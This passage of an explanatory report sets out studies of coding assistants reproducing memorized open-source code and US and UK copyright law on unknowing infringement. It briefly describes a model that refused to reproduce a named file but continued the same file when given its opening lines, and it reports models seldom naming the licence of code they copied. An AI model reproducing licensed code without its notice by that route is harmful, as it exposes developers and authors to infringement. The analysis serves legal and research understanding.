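The 0.1% and 1% figures are rates of matching code, not of infringement. The matches include standard lists and routine code that copyright may not protect, and code that a permissive licence allows the developer to use if the notice is included. The tests also miss copies that could infringe, such as a distinctive function of 140 characters, or a long one whose variables the model has renamed. The number of infringing copies in the 10,000 could be well below the number of matches or, less probably, above it.

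Matches are not spread evenly across developers. Someone who maintains a large old program might accept 10,000 suggestions without a single match, while someone who writes many short scripts could get several in a week. Small rates also add up across a company. If 100 developers used Copilot on Python as heavily as the people in the trial, they would see about 500 recitations in a 50-week year, although some would be licence texts or other passages that nobody would mind being copied.

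A rate per suggestion is hard to apply to a coding agent, which may write several files to complete a programming task. Matches per thousand lines, or per task, would be a better measure. Agents often create new files, where Copilot reproduced code most often. But they usually read much of the project first, and that kind of context made matches rare. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The agents in *E2E-SWE* reproduced runs of tokens from existing projects, but their task was to rebuild those projects, so the result doesn't show how often agents do this in everyday work.

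### Chat logs in the New York Times case

A lawsuit over prose provides a much larger sample of real use. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. PPC Land, a trade news site for online advertising, reported from court filings of 4 September 2026 that OpenAI's expert had found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in these conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts put the rate between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, depending on the publisher.

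That is almost 900 times lower than Ziegler's 0.10%, but the two numbers measure different things. The experts in the New York case searched for articles by a few publishers, and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with news. Ziegler checked Copilot's suggestions, which were entirely code, for matches with any code in its training data. Searching Copilot's logs for the code of a few companies would be the fair comparison, and it would also find very little.

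Deliberate prompting changes the result, according to the same filings. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to non-public models and to configurations that ordinary ChatGPT users don't see. They obtained parts of up to 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each work's text.

### Asking ChatGPT for methods that already exist

The remaining studies start from existing code and prompt a model to write it again. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, took 7,347 Java methods (Java's term for functions) from 146 popular copyleft projects on GitHub. They gave GPT-4 the first line of each method and the comment describing it, and asked five times for an implementation. A developer might well type such a request, though these used the original programmer's wording.

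Colombo and colleagues scored the answers with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that measures the share of matching tokens. They treated scores above 0.7 as suspicious and confirmed this threshold by reading examples on both sides of it. They left out methods of fewer than ten lines because they considered copying a danger only for non-trivial code. They also cite an experiment by Ciniselli and colleagues in which about 10% of a small model's predictions were Type 1 clones of its training code and about 80% were Type 2 clones. Clones were far less common among the more complex predictions.

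In a second test, the prompt also contained the rest of the method's class. The table covers the 6,917 methods for which GPT-4 gave usable answers.

| Prompt | Average of five answers above 0.7 | Most similar answer above 0.7 | Most similar answer scores 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line and comment | 1.48% | 3.35% | 0.88% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% | 8.85% |

Colombo and colleagues conclude that accepting copied code leads to more copying. Once a developer has accepted some copyleft code, the file resembles the original project, which makes the next suggestion more likely to resemble it too. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment tests the extreme case, in which every other method in the class matches the original. Given that much context, a good programmer who had never seen the project would also write something closer to the missing method, using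 the same field names and helper functions. The experiment had no reference model and no set of unseen methods for comparison, so the share of the increase in similarity that comes from memorization is unknown.

The researchers also tried a prompt with only the class's access methods, short routines that read or set a single value. For 631 methods that had already looked suspicious with the full class in the prompt, this raised the share of suspicious averages from 4.12% to 9.66%. Because these methods were selected, the relative increase is more informative than the percentages.

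Some matches are also weaker than their scores indicate. One method with a perfect JPlag score solves "New Year Chaos", a practice puzzle on the website HackerRank. Both versions print "Too chaotic", which the puzzle's instructions require.

Changing the temperature had little effect on the average result. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4's average answer was suspicious for 1.89% of methods, compared with 1.48% at the default of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduced the number of methods with suspicious averages from 84 to 63 among those with the highest scores, but high temperatures tend to produce worse code. Colombo and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to copy any known implementation, and found no sign that it could recognize when it was copying.

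### LiCoEval and the missing licence

A developer who receives copied code can still comply with a permissive licence if the assistant supplies the right licence and author. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models supply this information. To recognize copying without seeing a model's training data, it borrowed the idea of striking similarity from copyright law. Courts can infer copying, even without evidence that the copier had access to the original, when two works are so alike that independent creation is implausible.

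To find a threshold for code, Xu and colleagues used WizardCoder, an open model whose training data is public. They had it complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 functions that it had not seen. A few of its versions of unseen functions were identical to the originals, so a high text score alone could not establish copying. They settled on four conditions, all of which an output must meet:

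- The body of the original function is longer than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3. Each `if` or loop adds one.
- The text similarity is above 0.6 on at least one of three measures.
- At least one comment is identical.

Twenty-four outputs met the conditions, and all came from the training data. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with new functions and a second model and found 33 more, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then looked at the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average ruled out independent creation in 32.

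The clean separation partly reflects how Xu and colleagues chose the unseen functions. They removed any that closely resembled code in the training data, which excluded much of the common code that a model might write in the same way without copying a particular file. The standard also misses many real copies, as they acknowledge. Their example is a 27-line function with a similarity of 0.88, which fails the standard because it has no matching comments and too few branches. The Quake function that Copilot wrote out in 2021, comments included, would also fail because it has no branches.

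The benchmark contains 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files that stated a licence at the top. Half came from files that appeared in at least 54 projects. When a model's version was strikingly similar to the original, the researchers asked the model which licence applied.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence, permissive code | Correct licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
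| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 81% of 26 | 0 of 3 |
| WizardCoder-Python 13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% of 26 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 82% of 22 | 0 of 3 |
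| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | No cases |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 17 (0.41%) | 24% of 17 | No cases |
| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | No cases |
| CodeGemma 7B | 3 (0.07%) | 33% of 3 | No cases |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% of 1 | No cases |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | No cases | No cases |

These rates can't be converted into a rate for everyday work because the functions were widely reused and the test counted only near-certain copies. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

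Together, the 14 models produced only 25 strikingly similar copies of copyleft functions, and they named the right licence for two of them. Both correct answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the copies, perhaps because some developers had removed copyleft files from their training data, as StarCoder2's developers did.

The scores for permissive code are much higher, but they may overstate how well the models identify licences. About 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark were under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would score about 84% on permissive code and zero on copyleft code. The three GPT models scored between 81% and 85% on permissive code and zero on copyleft code, which is consistent with this pattern. Xu and colleagues suspect instead that some companies filter out admissions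 of copying copyleft code, and the benchmark results can't show which explanation is right.

The models gave these answers only because the researchers asked. A developer who doesn't suspect that a function is a copy has no reason to ask about its licence.

An earlier benchmark, *CodeIPPrompt* (2023), used prompts built from licensed code and reported intellectual property violations in every open model and commercial product tested. According to Colombo and colleagues, it found that a model prompted with the opening of a function from its training data had a more than 50% chance of returning copyleft code. Xu and colleagues object that the benchmark counts any reproduction of licensed code as a violation, although open-source licences allow reuse on conditions.

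### Starting from the original's own text

The least natural prompts contain a large part of the code that the tester hopes to get back. Adafruit, a company that sells open-source electronics, ran 332 such probes on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its managing director, Phillip Torrone, published the results, which AI Productivity summarizes in *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates*. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B reproduced 53% of `stats.py`, an example script for a small display. The summary gives no average for the 332 probes, so this result for one popular script does not show how often the models copy code.

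The tests of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, are more useful to developers because they included continuing a file, which is what a coding assistant does. The model refused about 60% of the time when asked to reproduce a file by name, but it never refused when the prompt contained the first 40% of the same file and a request to continue. Training a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text therefore does little for a developer who never makes such a request.

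Torrone also found that the models memorized code 10 to 100 times more than prose, whereas Al-Kaswan and colleagues had concluded that code models memorize less than natural-language models do. The two comparisons used very different material. Torrone's prose came from textbooks, and much of his code consisted of widely copied beginners' examples.

The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* used a similar prompt. They are programmers suing under pseudonyms, and they allege that Copilot reproduces their code without the licence notices. To claim damages, they had to show that this had happened to their own code. This account of their test comes from the defendants, GitHub and Microsoft, so it is the version least favourable to the plaintiffs. The first plaintiff, Doe 1, had written 54 lines of repetitive instructions. The plaintiffs typed the first 22 lines character for character, and Copilot returned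 18 more. The plaintiffs called these a "modified format" of the remaining 32 lines and conceded that the output was "not an exact match". Three of the five plaintiffs obtained examples, all from prompts of this kind.

GitHub and Microsoft argue that no real user would type such a prompt, and they are right about anyone who starts with an empty file. A developer editing a copy of Doe 1's file would have those 22 lines on the screen, and Copilot would receive them automatically. But that developer already has the original, and probably its licence, so would hardly be copying unknowingly.

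The output is also weak evidence that Copilot had memorized Doe 1's code. Any capable model could continue 22 lines of repetitive instructions in much the same way, and the plaintiffs had no reference model to rule this out.

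## Why copying without knowing it is still infringement

The rule that ignorance is no defence to copyright infringement comes from US cases about songs, a hotel radio and a magazine story, in which the defendants had copied in good faith.

### What the copyright owner has to prove

Under section 501 of the US Copyright Act, anyone who violates one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include reproducing the work, adapting it and distributing copies, is an infringer. In *On Memorization*, Authors Alliance quotes the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), which requires an owner to prove "ownership of a valid copyright" and the copying of original parts of the work. Neither depends on what the copier knew or intended, so liability is strict. The copier's knowledge can still affect the consequences, since only wilful infringement can be a crime and a court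 may reduce some damages for an innocent infringer.

The owner must still prove copying. Someone who writes the same thing without copying has a complete defence, called independent creation. Owners can rarely produce a witness to the copying, so courts infer it when the defendant had access to the work, meaning an opportunity to see or use it, and the two works are substantially similar.

### Copying from a forgotten memory

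In *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924), Judge Learned Hand held that unconscious copying is infringement because the author's right "does not depend upon the infringer's good faith". He described this as a new point of law. Jerome Kern's song "Ka-lu-a" had the same repeating accompaniment as a recent hit, "Dardanella". Kern swore that he had not knowingly borrowed it, and Hand gave him the benefit of the doubt because an established composer had little to gain from stealing an accompaniment and much to lose if anyone noticed. But the two figures were identical, the defendants could find nothing like them in earlier popular music, and Kern had certainly heard "Dardanella" often. Hand concluded that Kern had probably copied it unconsciously. He awarded the minimum of $250 and called the dispute trivial.

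The defendants also found an older piece, free of copyright, with substantially the same figure. Hand replied that a patented machine must be new, but a copyrighted song only has to be the author's own work, so "Dardanella" was protected even if someone had written the figure before. Anyone who wanted the older figure could take it from the older piece. By the same reasoning, a developer who copies a function from a GPL project is not excused by a similar routine in the public domain, unless the code came from that routine.

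The most famous case of subconscious copying concerns George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.*, compared it with "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then a second phrase three or four times, with the same grace note in the same place. The phrases were common, but the experts on both sides agreed that the pattern was highly unusual. Harrison testified that he developed the song from two guitar chords in Copenhagen and finished it in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston. He couldn't recall how the notes reached their final form.

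Owen, the trial judge, found that Harrison had not copied deliberately. He thought Harrison had chosen a combination of notes that he subconsciously knew had worked in another song. This was still infringement, and Owen considered it immaterial that Preston might have contributed part of the melody.

On appeal, Harrison pointed out that he wrote his song six years after hearing "He's So Fine". Pierce (1983), writing for the appeals court in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, replied that Harrison had admitted hearing it, and that a court could have inferred access even without the admission because the song had topped the US chart for five weeks. Harrison also argued that liability for subconscious copying would make copyright too much like patent law, under which even independent inventors can infringe. Pierce disagreed, because a songwriter who has not copied still has a defence.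 He distinguished a 1940 case, *Darrell v. Joe Morris Music*, in which the court found no liability for two nearly identical songs because the shared theme was trite, the earlier song had received little publicity, and the court believed the defendant's statement that he had never heard it.

In 2000 another appeals court accepted a much weaker case. Musicologize's *Three Boys Music Corp. v. Bolton* recounts that the court upheld a $5.4 million verdict against the singer Michael Bolton over a 1966 Isley Brothers song that he did not remember copying. The song had not been a major hit, and the evidence of access was mainly that Bolton had been a fan of the group as a teenager and that disc jockeys had played the song where he grew up. The judges said that they might not have reached the jury's conclusion themselves, but the jury was free to disbelieve Bolton and his co-writer, who had testified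 that they wrote their song independently.

### Copying what someone else supplied

Kern and Harrison had heard the earlier songs, and the jury found that Bolton had the chance to. A developer who accepts a model's suggestion may never have seen the original code, so the better comparison is with people who received copied material from someone else.

In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle Realty Co* (1931), a Kansas City hotel relayed radio broadcasts to its guests' rooms, including a copyrighted song that a local station repeatedly played without a licence. The hotel argued that it was not performing the song, because it had no say in what the station played. Justice Brandeis compared it to a business that hires an orchestra and lets the musicians choose the programme. He wrote that the hotel took the risk of infringing when it tuned in for commercial purposes, whether or not it knew the particular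 song would be played. The sentence from his opinion that later courts quote most often is "Intention to infringe is not essential under the act."

A company that turns on a coding assistant is in a similar position to the hotel, since it profits from output that it does not choose line by line. But the hotel was hardly innocent, because the music society that sued had already told it that it needed a licence. The Supreme Court also had to decide only whether relaying a broadcast counted as a performance. Alan Latman and William Tager, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Liability of Innocent Infringers of Copyrights* (1960), therefore called the famous sentence dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on. Courts have nevertheless treated it as the rule ever since, as Pierce did in Harrison's case.

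The magazine in *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944) is the closest match to the developer. Mercedes de Acosta wrote an unpublished screenplay about Clara Barton, founder of the American Red Cross, and invented a lover for her named Tom Maxwell. Beth Brown then put Maxwell and several other invented characters into her own biography of Barton. *Cosmopolitan* printed extracts in March 1942, believing they came from Brown's research.

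The proof of Brown's copying included a typing error. De Acosta had meant to call one character Ezra, but her typist misread the name as "Eyra" and De Acosta kept the mistake. Brown's book also had a character named Eyra. Errors can also reveal copied code, as a dummy email address did in one of StarCoder's outputs. Brown may also have had access to the screenplay through an agent who had received it and whom she later consulted about her research.

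All three judges agreed that *Cosmopolitan* had infringed, that it had to stop, and that it had to give up any profits. They disagreed on whether it also owed damages, and Judge Clark, writing for the majority, held that it did. Earlier judges had compared the innocent publisher to the buyer of a stolen horse, who has to return it even if he paid for it honestly. Clark also thought the magazine had weak grounds for its belief. Its editor had relied on Brown's assurances and on her reputation, though she was not known for historical research. If that were enough, he reasoned, a publisher could avoid damages by not asking questions.

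Hand, dissenting, accepted that a person who copies a copy has copied the original, "however unwittingly", and that someone who copies a work directly is liable even if he thinks it is free to use, because he meant to copy that work and accepted the risk. But *Cosmopolitan* had meant to copy only Brown. Hand compared the magazine to a traveller who carries off his own bag without knowing that someone else's watch is inside. He warned that, on the majority's view, even someone who copied a copy of a copy would be liable, and no amount of care could prevent it.

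Hand's objection applies almost exactly to the developer, but he dissented. The case concerned an unpublished work under New York law, which makes it a slightly weaker precedent for published code. However, the majority relied on federal copyright cases and considered them conclusive.

### Computer Associates v. Altai

In 1992 the same appeals court decided a software case with similar facts. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One of its components, ADAPTER, let the program run under different operating systems. In 1984 Claude Arney, a programmer who knew ADAPTER well, left for a competitor called Altai and took the source code with him, in breach of his employment agreement.

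Altai wanted its scheduler to run under a second operating system. Arney suggested putting the system-specific code into a separate component, which became OSCAR. He finished the first version in three months, copying about 30% of it from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew, and the company shipped OSCAR inside its products for about three years. James Williams, who had recruited Arney, learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988 and Arney admitted it.

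Altai's ignorance of the copying was no defense. The trial judge ordered it to pay $364,444 in damages and profits, and on appeal it conceded liability for that version. Altai was liable both because it had itself reproduced and sold the copied code and because an employer is generally liable for infringements that employees commit in the course of their work, as Latman and Tager noted.

Altai then replaced the copied code. Williams locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER and excluded him from the project. He gave the work to eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version, along with a description of the operating system services that the new code had to call. They finished in about six months, and Altai sent the new OSCAR to existing customers as a free upgrade. The appeals court held that the new version did not infringe, using a test that filters out the parts of a program that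 copyright does not protect. Altai still had to pay for the copies of the earlier version it had already sold.

The main difference from an AI suggestion is that Arney knew he was copying. His knowledge did not affect Altai's liability, which did not depend on anyone's state of mind, but it made the case much easier to prove because he could confess. A model cannot reliably report where its code came from.

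### A 20-line suggestion

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that retries failed network requests. The assistant returns 20 lines that match a function in a GPL library, with two variables renamed and no licence header. The developer accepts the code, and their company ships it in a closed-source product.

The library's author has owned the copyright since writing the function and didn't need to put a notice on it, although a US author must register the work before suing. The author must also prove copying. A near-verbatim match of 20 lines is good evidence if the lines contain arbitrary choices, and weaker evidence if most programmers would write them the same way. Copyright may not protect some or all of the lines, and copying unprotected lines is lawful.

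If the lines are protected, the developer infringes by saving them in the project, because that makes a copy, and the company infringes by distributing the product. Both acts would infringe even if the assistant's supplier made the first copy. The GPL would have allowed them if the company had met its conditions, but it did not, because nobody there knew about them. Copying only 20 lines into a large product is not a defense either. In *De Acosta*, the copied romance filled only part of Brown's book, and the court said that this could affect the size of the award but not liability.

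The developer's good faith doesn't come up anywhere in this analysis, except in working out what the company has to pay.

### Whether the model's exposure counts as access

Proving copying is the difficult step when the developer has never seen the library. The library's author will point out that the model was trained on it, and the developer will answer that the model's exposure to the library does not count as his own.

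The author has the stronger argument in principle. Access is only a way to show that one text came from another. *Cosmopolitan*'s editors had never seen de Acosta's screenplay, but even Hand agreed that the magazine had copied it, because the words had passed from de Acosta to Brown to the printed page. A model can pass on text in the same way. Someone who photocopies a page without reading it has still copied it, and whether the photocopier had "access" is irrelevant. Owen's view that Preston's contribution was immaterial also fits this argument, though less closely, because Harrison had heard the song himself.

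However, a book that contains a stolen passage always passes it on, while a model usually writes text that matches none of its sources. A file's presence in the training data shows that the model could have memorized it, but not that it did. Meeus and colleagues found near-verbatim copying in only a small share of the functions they tested.

The developer can also argue that the author's theory would make access meaningless. If training on a file gives access to everyone who uses the model, then millions of developers have access to nearly all public code. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). It observed that online streaming had made access to music trivially easy to show, and it abandoned a rule that had required less similarity when the proof of access was strong. The library's author can therefore still rely on training data to show access,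 but in that court strong proof of access no longer makes up for weak similarity.

Proving that the file was in the training data can be hard, because most suppliers keep that data private. An author who cannot obtain it in a lawsuit could argue that the file was widely distributed, as in the Harrison case, or that the two works are strikingly similar.

None of the older cases involved a machine that had processed the original, and Michael Goodyear, in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (2024), thinks it is still an open question who is liable for AI output. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, trace the copyright issues through eight stages, from creative works to a model's output, and deliberately do not say who should be liable. The reasoning in *De Acosta* seems hard to avoid when a passage is long and distinctive, but the model's exposure to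 the original adds very little when the passage is short and ordinary.

### Whether the developer can plead independent creation

A developer can honestly say that he never saw the library, but independent creation requires that the code not have come from the library by any route. If the assistant reproduced a memorized function, the developer's ignorance shows only that he copied innocently. He cannot claim independent creation, just as *Cosmopolitan* could not have claimed to have created Tom Maxwell independently.

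The defence could still succeed if the model would have written the same code without training on the library. The court in *Darrell* recognized that simple musical themes recur spontaneously. Simple functions do too, so the case gives the defence some support. A reference model that wrote the same lines could be evidence of this, unless it had learned them from another copy of the library's code.

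Few developers could produce this kind of evidence. They would need an earlier version of the model, or another model that had never trained on the library, and only the supplier is likely to have one. In the court that heard Bolton's case, proof of access and substantial similarity created a presumption of copying, which the defendant had to rebut. Under that rule, a developer could lose for lack of records that a third party holds.

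If the function appears in several hundred projects, the developer may say that nobody can tell which one the model copied. That is a good answer if programmers wrote the versions separately, but it makes no difference if they all descend from one library, because copying any of the copies means copying the original.

The defence requires only that no copying took place, so a developer who accepts generated code could raise it without having created anything. Goodyear notes that the US Copyright Office refuses to register output whose wording the AI system determined, but the defendant doesn't need to be an author to use the defence.

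### Reasons for the rule, and objections to it

One practical reason judges have given for ignoring innocence is that the copier is better placed to prevent the infringement than the author, who may not even know that the copier exists. Latman and Tager suggested asking which of two innocent parties could better have protected itself. They thought this test would put the loss on someone who accepts infringing material on an assurance that it is original, since that person can choose whom to deal with and can demand compensation in the contract.

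The other reason is that it is hard to prove what someone knew. Pierce wrote that a defence of innocent intent could therefore "substantially undermine" copyright. In the music cases, Kern could not say whether he had copied unconsciously, and Harrison could not remember how his melody had taken shape. If sincere witnesses cannot settle what they knew, a dishonest one could defeat most claims by denying any knowledge of copying.

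Both reasons apply only in part to coding assistants. The developer sees the generated code and the original author does not, but nothing in the code may suggest that it is a copy. The supplier has the training data, so it is much better placed to check. Still, a developer can choose an assistant that screens its output, and can search for distinctive lines. Proof may be easier than in the music cases, because an assistant's logs can show what it suggested and whether the developer had prompted it with the original. But the logs would not show whether the developer recognized the code, and a developer who did recognize it could easily use the assistant as an excuse.

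The strictness of the modern rule is fairly recent. Reese (2007), in *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law*, shows that early US law made innocent infringement easy to avoid. Under the first federal statute, in 1790, anyone who printed a protected book without consent was liable, but a seller was liable only if he knew the copies were unauthorized. Copyright also depended on formalities, including registration and, from 1802, a notice on each copy. Authors registered fewer than 800 works between 1790 and 1800 in seven states with surviving records, while more than 15,000 American publications are known from that period. A printer could assume, usually correctly, that a book without a notice was free to copy.

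Congress dropped the knowledge requirement for sellers in 1909. It then relaxed the copyright notice requirement in stages and abolished it in 1989, when the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Reese points out that most of these changes had nothing to do with innocent copiers. Strict liability remained after the safeguards that had made it reasonable were gone, and the only relief left was a possible reduction in what the copier must pay. Latman and Tager saw less change, because direct copiers had already been liable regardless of intent before 1909. Reese answers that early printers could nearly always have found out whether a work was protected. A developer using an assistant often can't, because the assistant leaves out the copyright notice even when the original author put one on every file.

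Other critics want to change the rule itself. Bell and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Restructuring Copyright Infringement*, call it unjust to apply a single regime to all infringement, because that regime largely ignores the user's blame and the cost of finding out who owns a work. They would treat inadvertent, ordinary and wilful infringement differently. A reply to them, *A Radical Restructuring*, argues for a negligence rule, under which a copier who took reasonable care would not be liable. It notes that Palgrave Macmillan, an academic publisher, prints an apology in its books for any accidental infringement where it could not trace the copyright owner. A negligence rule would protect a developer who had run a reasonable check, but it would leave the author without compensation whenever the check missed a copy. Courts would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable check for a tool that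 changes every few months.

Goodyear argues that strict liability would not necessarily deter infringement, because nobody precisely controls what the model produces. He would use a legal fiction to treat the AI system itself as the infringer, and hold users liable only if they had encouraged the infringement. His example is a student who asks a chatbot for a love song and gets lyrics close to Taylor Swift's. His deterrence argument is weaker for a software company, which can choose whether to use an assistant, which one to use, and how much to check its output before release. Strict liability gives the company a reason to make those choices carefully, even though it cannot predict any single output.

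Congress has made exceptions for innocent parties before. Evans's *"Safe Harbor" for the Innocent Infringer in the Digital Age* describes how online services, fearing liability for what their users posted, lobbied successfully for a conditional exemption. The exemption protects qualifying services from liability for their users' infringements, so it does not help a developer who has put copied code into a product.

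### Primary and secondary infringement in the United Kingdom

UK law still distinguishes between making copies and dealing in them, as US law did before 1909. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person who copies a work without permission, or who first puts copies into circulation, commits primary infringement and is liable regardless of what they knew. Secondary infringement covers acts such as importing or selling infringing copies, and a person is liable only if they knew or had reason to believe that the copies were infringing. The English Court of Appeal had held an innocent copier liable long before the Act, in *Mansell v. Valley Printing* (1908), which both sides discussed in *De Acosta*.

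A British developer who accepts the 20 lines is therefore in much the same position as an American one, and so is the company that releases the product. But a British shop that resells the software on disc becomes liable only if it keeps selling after it has reason to suspect infringement, such as a credible warning from the library's author. An American shop would be liable from the first sale.

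## Which matching code copyright protects

A match between an assistant's output and a repository is evidence that the code came from the repository. The repository's author must also show that copyright protects the matching part, and copyright often protects very little of ordinary code.

### What anyone may copy

Copyright covers only original work, meaning work that the author created with at least a little creative choice. Effort alone is not enough, so a programmer may spend a week working out the right three lines and still have no copyright in them.

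Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act also excludes any idea, procedure, system or method of operation, however the author describes it. The Supreme Court drew this line in the nineteenth century, in *Baker v. Selden*. Selden's book about his bookkeeping system included ruled forms, and Baker published forms with almost the same lines and headings. The Court held that anyone could use the system, and therefore also the forms it required.

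In the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1992), the case about the code that Claude Arney took to Altai, the judges applied this reasoning to software. If there are only one or two workable ways to write something, the idea and its expression merge, and copyright protects neither. The usual way to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an example:

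```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

Other versions are possible, but most are longer or slower. The judges held that efficiency can narrow a programmer's choices enough for merger to apply. They added that programmers seeking efficiency will often arrive at the same solution, so a shared efficient structure is weak evidence of copying.

Copyright also doesn't protect code dictated by constraints from outside the program. The Second Circuit listed five: the computer's hardware, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the customer's industry, and widely accepted programming practice. Greenspun, a programmer who has written about applying these rules, expects lawyers and experts to argue a lot about the last one.

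Courts also disregard material in the public domain. The judges mentioned "freely accessible program exchanges", a phrase that seems to describe GitHub, but open-source code on GitHub is still under copyright.

Finally, courts may excuse copying that is small and insignificant. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) note in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that US Copyright Office guidelines exclude names, titles and other short phrases from protection.

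### Sorting a 20-line function

The retry function from the earlier example shows how these rules work together. Suppose the GPL library's version reads as follows, and the assistant's version differs only in writing `delay` for `wait` and `failures` for `grudges`:

```
 1  import random, time
 2  import requests
 3  def fetch_json(url, tries=6):
 4      """Knock politely, then less politely, then go home."""
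 5      wait = 0.35
 6      grudges = {}
 7      for attempt in range(tries):
 8          try:
 9              r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
10              if r.status_code == 200:
11                  return r.json()
12              reason = r.status_code
13              pause = int(r.headers.get("Retry-After", 0))
14          except requests.ConnectionError:
15              reason = "silence"
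16              pause = 0
17          grudges[reason] = grudges.get(reason, 0) + 1
18          time.sleep(pause or wait * random.uniform(0.8, 1.3))
19          wait *= 1.7
20      raise RuntimeError(f"Nobody home at {url}: {grudges}")
```

In *Altai*, the Second Circuit set out a three-step test: abstraction, filtration and comparison. The judges designed it for a program's structure, but the doctrines behind the filtration step also apply to its text. A court starts with the original function in the library. The trial judge had filtered the defendant's program instead, and the appeals judges warned that this could lead a court to overlook a small but vital theft.

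**Abstraction** means describing the function at several levels of generality. The lowest level is the text. The next is a plan to request the data, note the reason for any failure, wait longer each time, and report a tally at the end. The highest is the purpose, which is to get data from an unreliable server.

An earlier appeals court decision, *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea and everything not needed for that purpose as expression. On that view, nearly all of the 20 lines could be protected, because there are many ways to write a retry function. The Second Circuit rejected this approach because each part of a program has its own idea.

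**Filtration** removes whatever copyright leaves free at each level.

| Lines | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Imports, a loop and the start of error handling | Free: standard practice |
| 3 | The function's name and inputs | Free: a short name, and inputs that follow from the task |
| 9–14 | The request, the success check, the pause the server asked for, the error type | Free: the `requests` library and the web's own standards fix these names |
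| 5, 18, 19 | A partly random wait that grows after each failure | Free as a technique; the exact numbers are choices, but only settings |
| 6, 16, 17 | A count of failures by reason, and a default value | Free: the usual way to count things in Python |
| 4, 15, 20 | The joke about knocking, the label "silence", the error message | Possibly protected: free choices of wording |

The four numbers on lines 5, 18 and 19 are strong evidence of copying, because nobody would arrive at all of them by chance. The function also waits needlessly after its last attempt, and this small flaw is further evidence. But copyright does not necessarily protect the features that are evidence of copying. The name Eyra helped to prove that Beth Brown had copied Mercedes de Acosta's screenplay, although copyright does not protect a single name.

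In the **comparison** step, the court compares what remains with the assistant's version and weighs its importance to the library as a whole. The assistant reproduced the joke, the label and nearly all of the error message. In *Altai*, a few macros (single instructions that trigger a series of operations) and parameter lists (the information that parts of a program pass to each other) also survived filtration. The appeals court still upheld the finding of no infringement, partly because these contributed little to the program. A claim over the 20 lines would probably fail for the same reason. The author could argue that the selection and order of the steps are creative as a whole, but the order mostly follows from the task, since a program cannot count a failure before it makes the request.

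Real programs are harder to sort. The treatise Digital Law Online points out that the judges did not describe their test in terms that computer scientists use, even though they are the experts who have to help courts apply it.

### Short idioms and long distinctive passages

The claim could be much stronger if the match were 300 lines long. For example, the assistant might have reproduced the library's whole networking module, with the same helper functions in the same order, the same comments explaining the author's decisions and the same jokes in the error messages. Each of these might be unprotected or trivial alone, but together they reflect hundreds of choices that neither efficiency nor any outside standard required, and they make up a substantial part of the library.

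A longer passage is more likely to be protected only because it usually contains more free choices. A 300-line table of HTTP status codes contains almost none, and neither does a long file that a code generator such as Thrift writes the same way for everyone. The `gcd` function is only four lines long, and even an exact copy of it takes nothing protected.

### Renamed and restructured code

Copied code can still infringe after the names in it are changed. Learned Hand explained in 1930 that protection could not be limited to the literal text, or "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The Second Circuit quoted him in *Altai* and accepted that copyright can protect a program's structure, such as how it is divided into parts and what information they exchange.

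How far a copy must depart from the original to avoid infringing depends on how much protected expression the original contains. Haviv and colleagues describe a range from thin to thick protection. A novel has thick protection, so a paraphrase that keeps its characters and plot can infringe. A mostly functional work has thin protection, which covers only identical or nearly identical copies. Most short functions are probably at the thin end. Renaming two variables would not help a developer whose function contained a protected core, because the copy would still be nearly identical, but rewriting the code with a different division into functions might help.

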